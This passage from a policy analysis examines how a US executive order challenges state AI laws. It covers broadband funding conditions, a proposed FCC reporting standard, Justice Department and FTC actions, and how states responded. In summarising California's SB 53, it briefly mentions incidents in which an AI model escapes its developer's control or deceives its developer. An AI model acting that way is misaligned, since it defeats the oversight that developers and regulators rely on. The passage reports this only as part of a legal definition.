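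That distinction could matter for AI. A condition on how a school district uses AI tutors bought with a federal grant would apply only to the funded program, while a promise not to enforce the state's chatbot law would affect companies and officials that have nothing to do with the grant. But the injunction is preliminary, so the court decided only that the local governments were likely to win.

Courts in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, have also allowed challenges to broad funding decisions. In March 2026 the appeals court there unanimously upheld an injunction against the government-wide spending freeze of early 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026). Venable's *First Circuit Allows Broad APA Relief Against Federal Funding Freeze* (2026) describes a ruling that plaintiffs can challenge an across-the-board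 funding decision, and that agencies should have considered how much recipients relied on the money. But the court limited orders requiring agencies to pay, so a state could get an AI condition struck down and still have to wait for its grant.

A dispute over the Digital Equity Act, part of the same 2021 law as BEAD, had a similar result. The act set aside $2.75 billion for work such as teaching digital skills, and Trump tried to end the program. A federal judge ruled that he could not do so on his own, but also held that the program unconstitutionally used race as a factor in awarding grants. Programs remained halted after the decision, according to *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026).

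### The strongest arguments against each condition

States challenging the broadband exclusion should rely mainly on the argument that NTIA lacks authority to impose it. Congress set each state's share, told NTIA to judge proposed uses of the money, and said nothing about AI. The argument that the Spending Clause requires clear notice of funding conditions rests on the same facts and is more likely to get past the limits on judicial review. The weak link between AI laws and rural networks supports both arguments but probably would not win the case alone. The argument that the exclusion is coercive is the weakest. The government's best defense may be that courts cannot review the decision, which would let it win without showing that the statute allows an AI condition.

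By contrast, the APA normally applies to discretionary grants, so an agency would have to give a sensible reason for its condition, and a state could sue in its own region. A western state could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision as binding precedent. But no formula entitles a state to the money, and some statutes let an agency choose recipients on very broad grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the answer to depend partly on each program's statute and regulations.

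For most of these grants, the best arguments against the condition are therefore that it is unrelated to the program and that the agency acted arbitrarily. An agency would struggle to explain why a state's chatbot law makes its schools less suitable for a grant to hire counselors. It could more easily justify the condition on a grant to test AI in hospitals if state law prevented the tests. Agencies can also defend conditions on new grants more easily than on old ones, because a state can read the condition before it applies. But if an agency copied the vague wording of section 5(b), a state could still object that it had no clear notice of what it was agreeing to.

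## A federal reporting standard for AI models

Section 6 of the order directs FCC chairman Brendan Carr to open a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. If the standard were valid, companies could stop complying with those laws, whereas the funding conditions would leave them in force but make them expensive for states to keep. By early December 2026 the FCC had apparently not opened the proceeding, and it probably lacks the power to adopt such a standard.

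### What Carr has to do

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has 90 days to start the proceeding, counted from the publication of the Commerce list. Some accounts counted from the order itself, including FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order to ban* (2025) and Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*. That would have made the proceeding due in March 2026. Axios gave the sequence correctly. If Commerce had published on the last day allowed, Carr would have had until 9 June. He has no deadline until Commerce publishes, but he could start earlier because an FCC chairman does not need the list to ask the public about AI.

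The FCC could satisfy section 6 by issuing a notice of inquiry. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) explains that the agency uses these notices to gather information and uses a notice of proposed rulemaking to propose rules. A later "report and order" adopts the rules or announces that there will be none. Before the FCC could displace any state law, it would still have to propose a standard, take comments and win a majority vote of its commissioners, of whom Carr is only one.

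The order does not specify which developers would report under the standard, what they would report, or to whom. It also doesn't explain when a state law would "conflict" with the standard, so it is unclear whether a state law that requires more than the standard would count as a conflict.

### The state duties a standard could displace

The most likely targets are the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 has the longest list of duties now in force. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model's use of deception against its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The table lists the main reporting duties under SB 53 and the incident reporting rule in New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force.

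| Law | What the developer reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Its safety plan, if it is a large developer | The public | Reviewed every year; major changes published within 30 days |
| California SB 53 | A transparency report on a new or substantially changed frontier model | The public | By the time it releases the model |
| California SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, if it is a large developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets |
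| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

New York also requires large developers to publish safety plans. Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the only state law that also requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds signs of a consensus around publishing safety plans, which bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would also require.

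This weakens the claim that these laws impose conflicting requirements on companies. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's ordinary deadline and California's. It still has to fill in two sets of forms, and it may have to decide whether an event counts as an incident under each state's definition. This adds real work, but companies large enough to build frontier models can handle it more easily than most.

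A reporting standard might not displace everything in these laws. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026), and a rule about what companies disclose would not obviously affect how they may treat their staff. It is less clear whether the standard would displace Illinois' audits, because an audit produces a report but its main purpose is to have someone outside the company check its work.

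Section 6 could also affect labels on AI-made content. California amended its AI Transparency Act in October 2025 to require large online platforms to label it. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which is critical of state AI laws, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law's "unintended consequences" and privacy risks before it took effect. By then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. Labeling is a better example of states copying an untested rule than the frontier AI laws are.

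Broadcasters have a similar interest. According to Radio Ink's *AI Executive Order May Have FCC and States on Collision Course*, New York requires audible disclaimers in political advertisements that use AI-generated material, and Oregon requires campaigns to disclose any use of AI. The article treats these rules as open to preemption under section 6. But the order refers to a standard "for AI models", and a disclaimer rule regulates the campaign or the station that runs the advertisement. The FCC would have to read "AI models" broadly to include disclaimer rules or a platform's labels.

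### Carr's inquiries and the attorneys general

In September 2025, before Trump signed the order, Carr raised the possibility of using the Communications Act, the 1934 statute that gives the FCC most of its powers, to preempt state AI rules like California's and New York's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025). Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that he had "heavy handed" laws in mind, but that experts doubted the agency had the authority.

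On 30 September 2025 the FCC opened separate proceedings on obstacles to building wireline and wireless communications networks. The wireline notice deals almost entirely with permits, fees and delays in laying cable. The FCC asks in a single sentence of paragraph 53 whether it should consider if state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit telephone service. Carr's statement on the notice does not mention AI. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, warned in her statement that the FCC's authority over the subject was "dubious at best".

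In the wireless notice, the FCC goes further and asks commenters to "provide legal theories" on how it could preempt state AI regulations, according to a summary by the law firm HWG LLP, *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). This wording suggests the FCC had not yet settled on a theory of its own, although agencies often ask the public about the limits of their authority.

Twenty-three attorneys general, from 22 states and the District of Columbia, responded to the wireline notice on 17 December 2025. In Arizona and other states' *Reply Comments* (2025), they urged the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide whether to preempt state AI laws. The bipartisan group included the attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah. On 15 January 2026, nineteen states made much the same case in the wireless proceeding, in California and other states' *Reply Comments* (2026). The Electronic Privacy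 Information Center (EPIC, 2026) also filed comments in both proceedings, and two other advocacy groups joined its first filing.

Six days after Trump signed the order, the attorneys general filed comments in WC Docket No. 25-253, the wireline inquiry. They were replying to comments that business groups had submitted in November, not to section 6 of the order. The inquiry concerns whether state laws stop companies from offering telephone service, while the proceeding under section 6 would concern what AI developers must disclose. If Carr opened that proceeding, states would have to file again, although most of their arguments would still apply.

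Because the wireless proceeding, Docket No. 25-276, is already at the proposed-rule stage, the FCC could try to rule on state AI laws there sooner, without waiting for Commerce. The states anticipated this and objected that they can't respond properly because the notice never defines AI or identifies the laws at risk. Courts sometimes strike down rules for that reason.

On the day the attorneys general filed, Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC would follow the order. "We're going to initiate a proceeding," he said, and "We're open-minded on where that goes." He may have been less neutral than he sounded, since he had already praised the order for targeting "excessive state regulations". According to FedScoop, he also suggested at the hearing that the FCC is not independent of the president.

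### What section 253 allows

Carr has relied most on section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. Under it, state laws may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing a telecommunications service, but states may impose competitively neutral rules that are necessary to protect public safety or consumers. Morrison Foerster thought the FCC might base a standard under section 6 of the order on this provision.

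The simplest way to use the statute would be to treat an AI model as a telecommunications service, but the statute's definitions make that very difficult. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A telephone call fits this description because the network delivers the words the caller spoke. A chatbot composes something new in response to a question, which looks much more like what the statute calls an "information service", a category that includes generating, transforming and retrieving information over a network. Arizona and other states make this argument, citing a 2025 decision in which the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals treated it as undisputed that websites and online platforms offer information services.

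Business groups have a more plausible theory, based on telephone companies' own use of AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS (2025), a telecommunications trade group, both urged the FCC to use section 253 against state barriers. In passages the attorneys general quote, the two groups point to AI that manages networks, routes calls and detects spam. The attorneys general also describe comments from the CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, which argued that required AI studies, audits or disclosures can act as indirect bans on construction.

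This theory could work against some laws. If a state barred telephone companies from using AI to route calls until a regulator had approved an audit, a company might fairly claim that the rule kept it from offering a competitive service. But SB 53 puts no duty on a telephone company that uses someone else's model. The FCC would have to argue that the developer's reporting costs raise the model's price so much that the telephone company cannot provide service.

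Courts require a closer connection than that. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a local rule must actually or effectively prohibit service, and that the mere possibility of prohibition is not enough. The FCC has long used a looser test, under which a rule is invalid if it "materially" inhibits a company's ability to compete. In 2018 it used that test to limit the fees cities charge for small wireless antennas, and the Ninth Circuit later upheld the limits. But those fees fell directly on companies building networks, whereas it would be hard even to measure what an AI developer's incident reports cost a telephone company.

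Under section 253(d), the FCC preempts particular state requirements after giving notice and taking comments. In its wireline notice, the agency tentatively concluded that it may also declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with section 253, as it did in 2018 with freezes on network construction. Those freezes stop construction almost by definition, but AI laws are much more varied. AI laws include rules on deepfakes, rents, medical advice and catastrophic risk, and the FCC would have to explain how they all block telephone service.

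Even if the FCC overcame these objections, it could use section 253 only to limit what states require. The section does not authorize the agency to make an AI developer publish a safety plan or report an incident, so the FCC would need another source of authority to impose the federal standard the order describes.

### Preemption without the power to regulate

The attorneys general rely heavily on *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The FCC had classified broadband as an information service and repealed most of its net neutrality rules. It had also barred states from adopting similar rules. The court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. It held that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

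The FCC had argued in that case that leaving broadband unregulated was itself a federal policy that state rules would undermine. The court answered that an agency cannot give up its authority over a subject and still keep others from regulating it. Similarly, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its net neutrality law in 2022, and the Second Circuit upheld New York's law on low-cost broadband in 2024. The FCC would have a harder case with AI developers than it had with broadband companies, because it has never regulated AI developers.

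In *Mozilla*, the court struck down the FCC's ban on a whole class of state rules but did not rule out preempting a particular state law that conflicted with a valid federal one. To preempt a state AI law on that basis, the FCC would first need a valid federal rule about AI models, and the Communications Act does not mention AI. The agency can sometimes regulate beyond its express powers if it needs to do so to carry out a duty Congress gave it, but courts have insisted that it identify the duty. Gomez told senators in December that without a comprehensive federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt".

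The FCC has authority over some uses of AI. In 2024 it ruled that calls with AI-generated voices fall under a law restricting "artificial" voices in automated calls. That ruling had a solid legal basis because Congress had already regulated such calls. The same year, the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements, and Carr, then a commissioner, dissented. Such rules could conceivably conflict with some state disclaimer laws, but they would not affect SB 53.

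After *Loper Bright*, the FCC would need more than a plausible reading of the Communications Act to support a standard. Arizona and other states also invoke the major questions doctrine, and they warn that the FCC's theory would let it oversee any business that uses software. They suggest, for example, that the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief with citations invented by AI. The FCC would surely disclaim that result, but it has not explained where its authority would end.

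The attorneys general have the better argument on the main question, although they are interested parties and some of their examples are strained. The FCC might persuade a court that section 253 blocks a state AI law aimed at telephone networks, but it is unlikely to persuade one that the section blocks laws on the safety of AI models.

### Whether the FCC has opened the proceeding

No public source examined for the period up to early December 2026 reports an FCC proceeding under section 6. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviewed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws on 29 November, lists the order, the White House's recommendations to Congress and the FTC's proposed statement, but no FCC proceeding. If one had begun by then, it would have belonged on that list.

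The FCC's August 2026 regulatory agenda does not include an AI reporting standard either, but this is weaker evidence because the agenda covers only rules likely to have a significant economic effect on small businesses. It also omits the wireline inquiry, even though that inquiry exists. The most likely explanation for the omission of a reporting standard is that Carr is waiting for the Commerce list.

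Carr's FCC is willing to override states in other areas. *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was circulating a draft order to preempt California's rules on retiring copper telephone lines, as AT&T had requested. Telephone lines are central to the FCC's authority, whereas AI models are at best marginal to it. The agency may therefore be waiting for a stronger legal basis as well as for Commerce, although Carr has not said so.

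### Setting federal duties or only removing state ones

The wording of section 6 permits a federal standard that requires disclosure or one that leaves it voluntary, and the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" framework favors the second. Suppose the FCC required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a federal office within 15 days, and barred states from asking for more. A company would no longer owe New York a report within 72 hours, but the federal government would still learn of the incident. If the FCC instead decided that voluntary disclosure was sufficient and barred states from requiring anything, the company could keep the incident to itself.

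The first kind of standard would be better for the public but needs more legal authority, because the FCC would have to impose requirements on AI developers as well as restrain states. It would also invite the First Amendment objection that the order raises against state disclosure laws, because the limits on compelled speech apply to the federal government as well as to California. The second kind avoids that objection but is close to what the court rejected in *Mozilla*.

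The FCC standard would preempt only "conflicting" state laws. If the FCC set a 15-day deadline, New York's 72-hour rule would probably survive, because a company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. To displace New York's rule, the FCC would have to bar states from setting stricter requirements than its own. The Supreme Court let it do that for technical standards for cable television signals in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), but Congress had given the FCC authority over that subject.

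California's SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, which excludes a federal standard that merely removes state duties. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rules is treated as complying with California's incident-reporting requirement. If the FCC's aim were to spare companies from reporting twice, a sufficiently strong federal rule could do much of that in California without preempting state law.

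Congress could give a federal agency the authority that the FCC lacks, and lawmakers there have also considered whether federal rules should override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast.

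At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and preempt only state laws that directly conflict with federal law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

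Fiefia's division would assign the main subject of the frontier AI laws to the federal government, so even some opponents of the order might accept a federal standard with substantial duties. Schruers and Butler could still disagree about whether the standard should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor would keep stricter state rules, so some of the differences that companies dislike would remain. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter, which could be hard if a state required faster incident reports but the federal rule covered more kinds of incident.

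## How money and lawsuits together press on a legislature

The order gives the administration two ways to act against the same state law. The Task Force can ask a court to strike it down, and NTIA can withhold broadband money from the state until it changes the law. By early December 2026, the Justice Department had intervened in one xAI lawsuit against a state AI law and filed a brief supporting another, but no state had lost money under the order.

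| | Lawsuit | Broadband exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the government needs | A judge who agrees that the law is unlawful | A Commerce list, an AI policy notice and a refusal by NTIA |
| When it can affect a legislature | Usually once the state faces a suit it might lose | As soon as legislators believe they might lose money |
| Who bears the cost | The state's lawyers and, if the state loses, the people the law protects | People who would have used the broadband money |
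| What happens to the law | A court blocks it | It stays in force unless the state gives it up |

Most of the people who would lose broadband money have no part in the AI law. They might be jobseekers who need training or patients who would see a doctor by video. This is unfair to them, but it makes the threat more effective, because a state broadband office or a rural legislator with no opinion on AI now has a reason to oppose an AI bill.

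### How one listing could trigger both

The Commerce list determines which states lose broadband money. It is also meant to be a road map, as S&P Global Market Intelligence calls it, for the Task Force's lawsuits.

If Commerce called California's SB 53 onerous and referred it to the Task Force, the Task Force could sue in a federal court in California. Once NTIA issued its notice, California would also be ineligible for non-deployment funds and would have to challenge that decision in Washington, D.C. A judge in California might uphold SB 53 under the First Amendment, but the state could still lose the funds because a law can be onerous without being unlawful. If California won the funding case instead, the suit against SB 53 would continue.

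Repealing SB 53 would probably end both the funding dispute and the lawsuit. A state would have to win both to keep its law and its money, so the two threats together are more powerful than either alone.

### The Task Force and the Colorado case

The Attorney General created the Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Task Force's "sole responsibility", according to the memo, is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The Attorney General or a designee chairs the group, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Other members come from the department's senior offices and its Civil Division, which represents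 the government in non-criminal cases.

The Justice Department's first case over a state AI law began as a private lawsuit. On 9 April, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The company made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department asked to join the suit on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day.

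The government argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. First, the law makes companies prevent disparate impact they did not intend. If a hiring tool passes fewer applicants from one group, the company will be under pressure to adjust it with race or sex in mind, which the government considers discrimination. Second, the law exempts efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the government says this exemption authorizes companies to discriminate.

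Both arguments are open to serious objections. Employers have been liable for unintended disparate impact under federal employment law for decades, so the first argument would cast doubt on that law as well. The exemption is also narrower than it sounds. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering systems used to expand a "pool" of applicants, customers or participants. Advertising a job more widely does not by itself mean favoring anyone in hiring.

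No court has ruled on these arguments. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, partly because the legislature might change the law before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. The ban also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its text is not limited to violations by xAI.

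xAI does not have to request that injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules under the law. The state replaced the 2024 law on 14 May, and companies must comply with the new one from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). As of 16 November, the court's docket showed neither a request for an injunction nor a ruling. Colorado's new law could therefore take effect while its attorney general still cannot enforce it.

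So a lawsuit, like a funding threat, can influence a state before any ruling if the state would rather pause enforcement than litigate. But Colorado is a poor guide to how other states would respond, because Weiser had himself criticized state-by-state regulation and Governor Polis also had reservations about the law. An attorney general who had campaigned for an AI law would have less reason to agree to stop enforcing it.

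### Whether Colorado counts as enforcement of the order

On 14 June, the Associated Press reported in an article published by ABC News that the White House had given "no indication" of carrying out its threats to enforce the order by challenging state AI laws in court or withholding money. The Justice Department had joined the Colorado case seven weeks earlier.

The court record shows that the department joined the case. The AP's statement can be accurate if it refers only to lawsuits the administration started itself or publicly described as enforcing the order. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) mentions neither the order nor the Task Force. It also did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether the case was part of the Task Force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

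The department also did not need the order to join the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as of general public importance, and xAI had already made an equal-protection claim. Joining on that basis may also explain why, as Cooper and colleagues note, the government's complaint does not raise the law's effects on other states, even though interstate commerce is the first legal ground in the order.

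In substance, though, the case does what the order called for. The order named only one state law, Colorado's, and the head of the Civil Division repeated the order's complaint that the law would force AI models "to produce false results". The administration has gone to court over a state AI law, although the AP's sentence could be read to mean that it had not.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

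The Justice Department did invoke the order two months later, against a law that was much harder to describe as ideological. Minnesota's legislature had voted almost unanimously to ban AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July 2026, shortly before the ban took effect on 1 August, arguing that it violated the First Amendment.

In August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party to the case. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department argued that Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" was broader than the one in federal law and would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that hinder national and economic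 security.

The point about the definition has some merit. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that some free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, also thought parts of the law went too far. But a state law can be broader than a federal one without conflicting with it, and the security argument is hard to connect to a ban on undressing people in pictures.

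xAI lost the first round. On 31 July the judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law immediately because the company had waited nearly three months after its signing to ask. On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction, again citing the delay and finding no irreparable harm. He left the First Amendment question for later, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

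The case makes the White House's promise to spare laws protecting consumers and children look less reliable. The judge cited a study that found an AI tool had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days. A legislature drafting a law on sexual deepfakes can no longer assume that the subject alone will keep the Justice Department from opposing the law in court.

### The Task Force's record to December 2026

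The department had apparently not started its own lawsuit against a state AI law by early December. It is unclear how much the Task Force contributed to the Colorado and Minnesota cases. The Civil Rights Division helped bring the Colorado case, but the January memo does not list the division as a Task Force member, although the Attorney General may add members.

Relying on private suits saves the department some work, since the company has already found a claim and gathered evidence of harm. It also lets companies largely choose which laws are challenged. Both cases came from xAI, which had also sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. A state law that no company is willing to attack in public may be safer than it appears from the order.

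In November the department created a second group with a similar name but a different purpose. The Super Intelligence Task Force (the administration now calls AI "super intelligence") will prosecute people who misuse the technology, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

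The announcement does not explain what will happen to the older Task Force. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office also supplies the older group's vice chair, leads the new group with Stephen Weiss. Weiss said he wanted to "harden regular reporting on SI risk" and make sure companies have strong internal controls. California's SB 53 has similar aims, so the department might find it awkward to attack that law as a needless burden, although it could still object to a state imposing such requirements.

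### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has proposed a way to challenge state AI laws through the companies that must obey them. It published the proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until 31 July.

According to the FTC, AI companies have told users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to answer requests accurately. A company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them. Under the FTC's theory, mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception, and trying to comply with a state law is not a defense. The FTC concludes that a state law is preempted to the extent that it requires such deception, because a company cannot obey both that law and federal law.

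A bank might buy a credit-scoring model from a developer who, worried about liability in Colorado, has adjusted the scores to narrow a gap between groups without telling the bank. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has misled the bank, which expected the most accurate scores available. The developer could avoid the problem by disclosing the adjustment. Arnold & Porter explain that the notice would have to be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service might not suffice.

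Moriarty argued that the option of disclosure is also the theory's main weakness, because a company that discloses can obey both laws. The FTC could instead rely on a looser form of preemption, which applies when a state law obstructs a federal law's purpose. It might argue that state liability pushes developers to make adjustments that are hard to explain fully. But the FTC Act is a general ban on deception, and a court may doubt that Congress meant it to displace state discrimination laws.

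Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about how a model answers as editorial judgments, and that the FTC's undefined terms are unconstitutionally vague. The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, not opinions. But it would still be pressing companies to describe their models' aims prominently, even though the order objects to state laws partly because they compel companies to speak.

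The FTC's choice of example does not help it either, because its main target was Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC's case against the replacement law is weaker because it depends on how Colorado might hold developers liable for what their customers do.

The statement was probably still a proposal in early December, since Broadband Breakfast described it as one on 29 November. A final version would not strike down any law by itself, but it could affect a legislature by giving companies a defense when a state sues them and an argument in committee hearings. Unlike the broadband exclusion, it would not cost the state any federal money.

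### How much three states could lose

The sum at risk is roughly a state's BEAD allocation minus the cost of its main construction plan. The table estimates this sum for California, which has the best-known frontier AI law; Colorado, which the order names; and West Virginia, where the money is large compared with the state's budget. The allocations are those NTIA announced in June 2023.

| | California | Colorado | West Virginia |
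|---|---|---|---|
| BEAD allocation | $1.86 billion | $827 million | $1.21 billion |
| Main plan | About $1.4 billion | About $410 million (assumed) | About $640 million (inferred) |
| Sum at risk | About $460 million | About $410 million (assumed) | About $570 million |
| Annual state budget | About $321 billion | About $44 billion | About $20.4 billion |
| Sum at risk as a share of one year's budget | 0.14% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
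| Illustration: expected loss at a 10% chance | $46 million | $41 million | $57 million |
| Illustration: expected loss at a 50% chance | $230 million | $205 million | $285 million |

The figures are not equally reliable. California's plan cost is the rounded value of the award the state accepted in November. Colorado's is based on the assumption that the state saved half of its allocation, as states did on average, and the true figure could be quite different. For West Virginia, the leftover sum is the reported figure, and the plan's cost is the allocation minus that sum.

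The subtraction probably overstates the loss a little. For Nebraska it would give about $361 million, but the state had only about $340 million left, presumably because the difference went on running the program. California's real sum may likewise be closer to $400 million. The second construction round will reduce these sums further. The budgets are also not strictly comparable, since California's total leaves out most federal money.

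The last two rows show a legislature's average loss if the chance of NTIA withholding the money were 10 or 50 percent. Nobody knows the real chance. For a state to lose the money for good, Commerce has to list its law, NTIA has to bar the state, and the courts have to let that stand. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, were 50, 50 and 40 percent, the overall chance would be 10 percent.

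At that level the expected loss is a little over $1 per resident in California and about $32 in West Virginia. A California legislator who thinks SB 53 does any real good could reasonably ignore a loss that small. A West Virginia legislator would have more reason to hesitate, especially over a bill that few voters had asked for.

These averages can understate the pressure. A state either gets the money or doesn't, and a governor whose AI law cost the state $570 million could not defend it by saying the chance of losing the money had been only 10 percent. But the state would lose the money once, while an AI law may protect people for many years.

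### What makes the threat stronger or weaker

The threat is strongest in states where rural internet service is poor and the leftover money is large compared with the state budget. Those are not necessarily the states that regulate AI most. California has passed more AI laws than most states, but it would lose the smallest share of its budget of the three states in the table. The exclusion might therefore do more to discourage small rural states from passing a first AI law than to eliminate the laws the administration dislikes most.

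If a state already has a law that Commerce is likely to list, and its legislators expect to lose the money over it, another bill adds nothing to the loss. California could pass more AI laws without raising the amount at risk, unless it first repealed SB 53. Each new law would still give the Task Force or a company something else to challenge in court.

Because the word "onerous" is vague, cautious legislators may drop a bill when they cannot tell whether it is safe. Others, who cannot tell what to change, will conclude that they may as well pass the version they prefer.

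Delay weakens the threat more than it strengthens it. Many legislatures do most of their work between January and May, and the list and the notice were both due in March. If Commerce and NTIA had published them on time, legislators would have known which laws were named and how much money was at stake when they voted. Instead they had only the order's general warning. Each missed deadline also gives them reason to think enforcement is less likely.

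A state can also often wait to see whether Commerce lists its law, because the legislature can still amend or repeal it before NTIA gives the money to anyone else. Giving up the law beforehand makes sense mainly if the legislature might be out of session when the list comes out and the governor would not call a special session, or if legislators doubt that Commerce would take an amended law off the list.

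The threat of a lawsuit is more credible to legislators because the Justice Department has already joined one. It entered the Colorado case 15 days after xAI filed it, before the law had taken effect. But Minnesota kept its law in force despite the department's brief, and so far the state's main burden has been defending it.

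## How states responded

States continued to regulate AI after the order, but legislators in several Republican-led states dropped or weakened bills in the first half of 2026. In Louisiana and Missouri, they said they feared losing broadband money. In Utah, Tennessee and Florida, the White House contacted state politicians directly, and reports of those cases do not quote anyone citing the money as a reason. Illinois and New York, both led by Democrats, adopted frontier AI laws despite the order.

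| State | Bill | What happened | Stated role of broadband money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | About 20 bills on various subjects | Sponsors had shelved seven by 1 April 2026 | The reason at least two sponsors gave |
| Missouri | Liability for harm caused by AI | Stalled in the Senate in March | Opponents' main reason |
| Utah | HB 286, on frontier models | Never had a final House vote | None reported |
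| Tennessee | SB 2171, on frontier models and chatbots | Sponsor removed the frontier model rules in April | None reported |
| Florida | SB 482, on chatbots and children | Senate passed versions of it twice; House refused to consider it | None reported |
| Colorado | Replacement for the 2024 discrimination law | Governor signed it on 14 May | None reported |
| Illinois | SB 315, on frontier models | Governor signed it in July | Sponsor dismissed the threat |
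| New York | RAISE Act, on frontier models | Governor signed it in December 2025 | None reported |

### Counting the bills

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState cited by S&P Global Market Intelligence. The total is a poor measure of how heavily states regulate developers, because "AI-related" could cover a ban on sexual deepfakes as well as a frontier AI law.

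The evidence for 2026 is mostly about bills rather than enacted laws. In June, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, ABC News reported. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state with a 2026 session considered legislation to regulate AI. CCIA, a technology trade group, has an interest in showing that companies face a patchwork of laws, but its account agrees with Gluck's.

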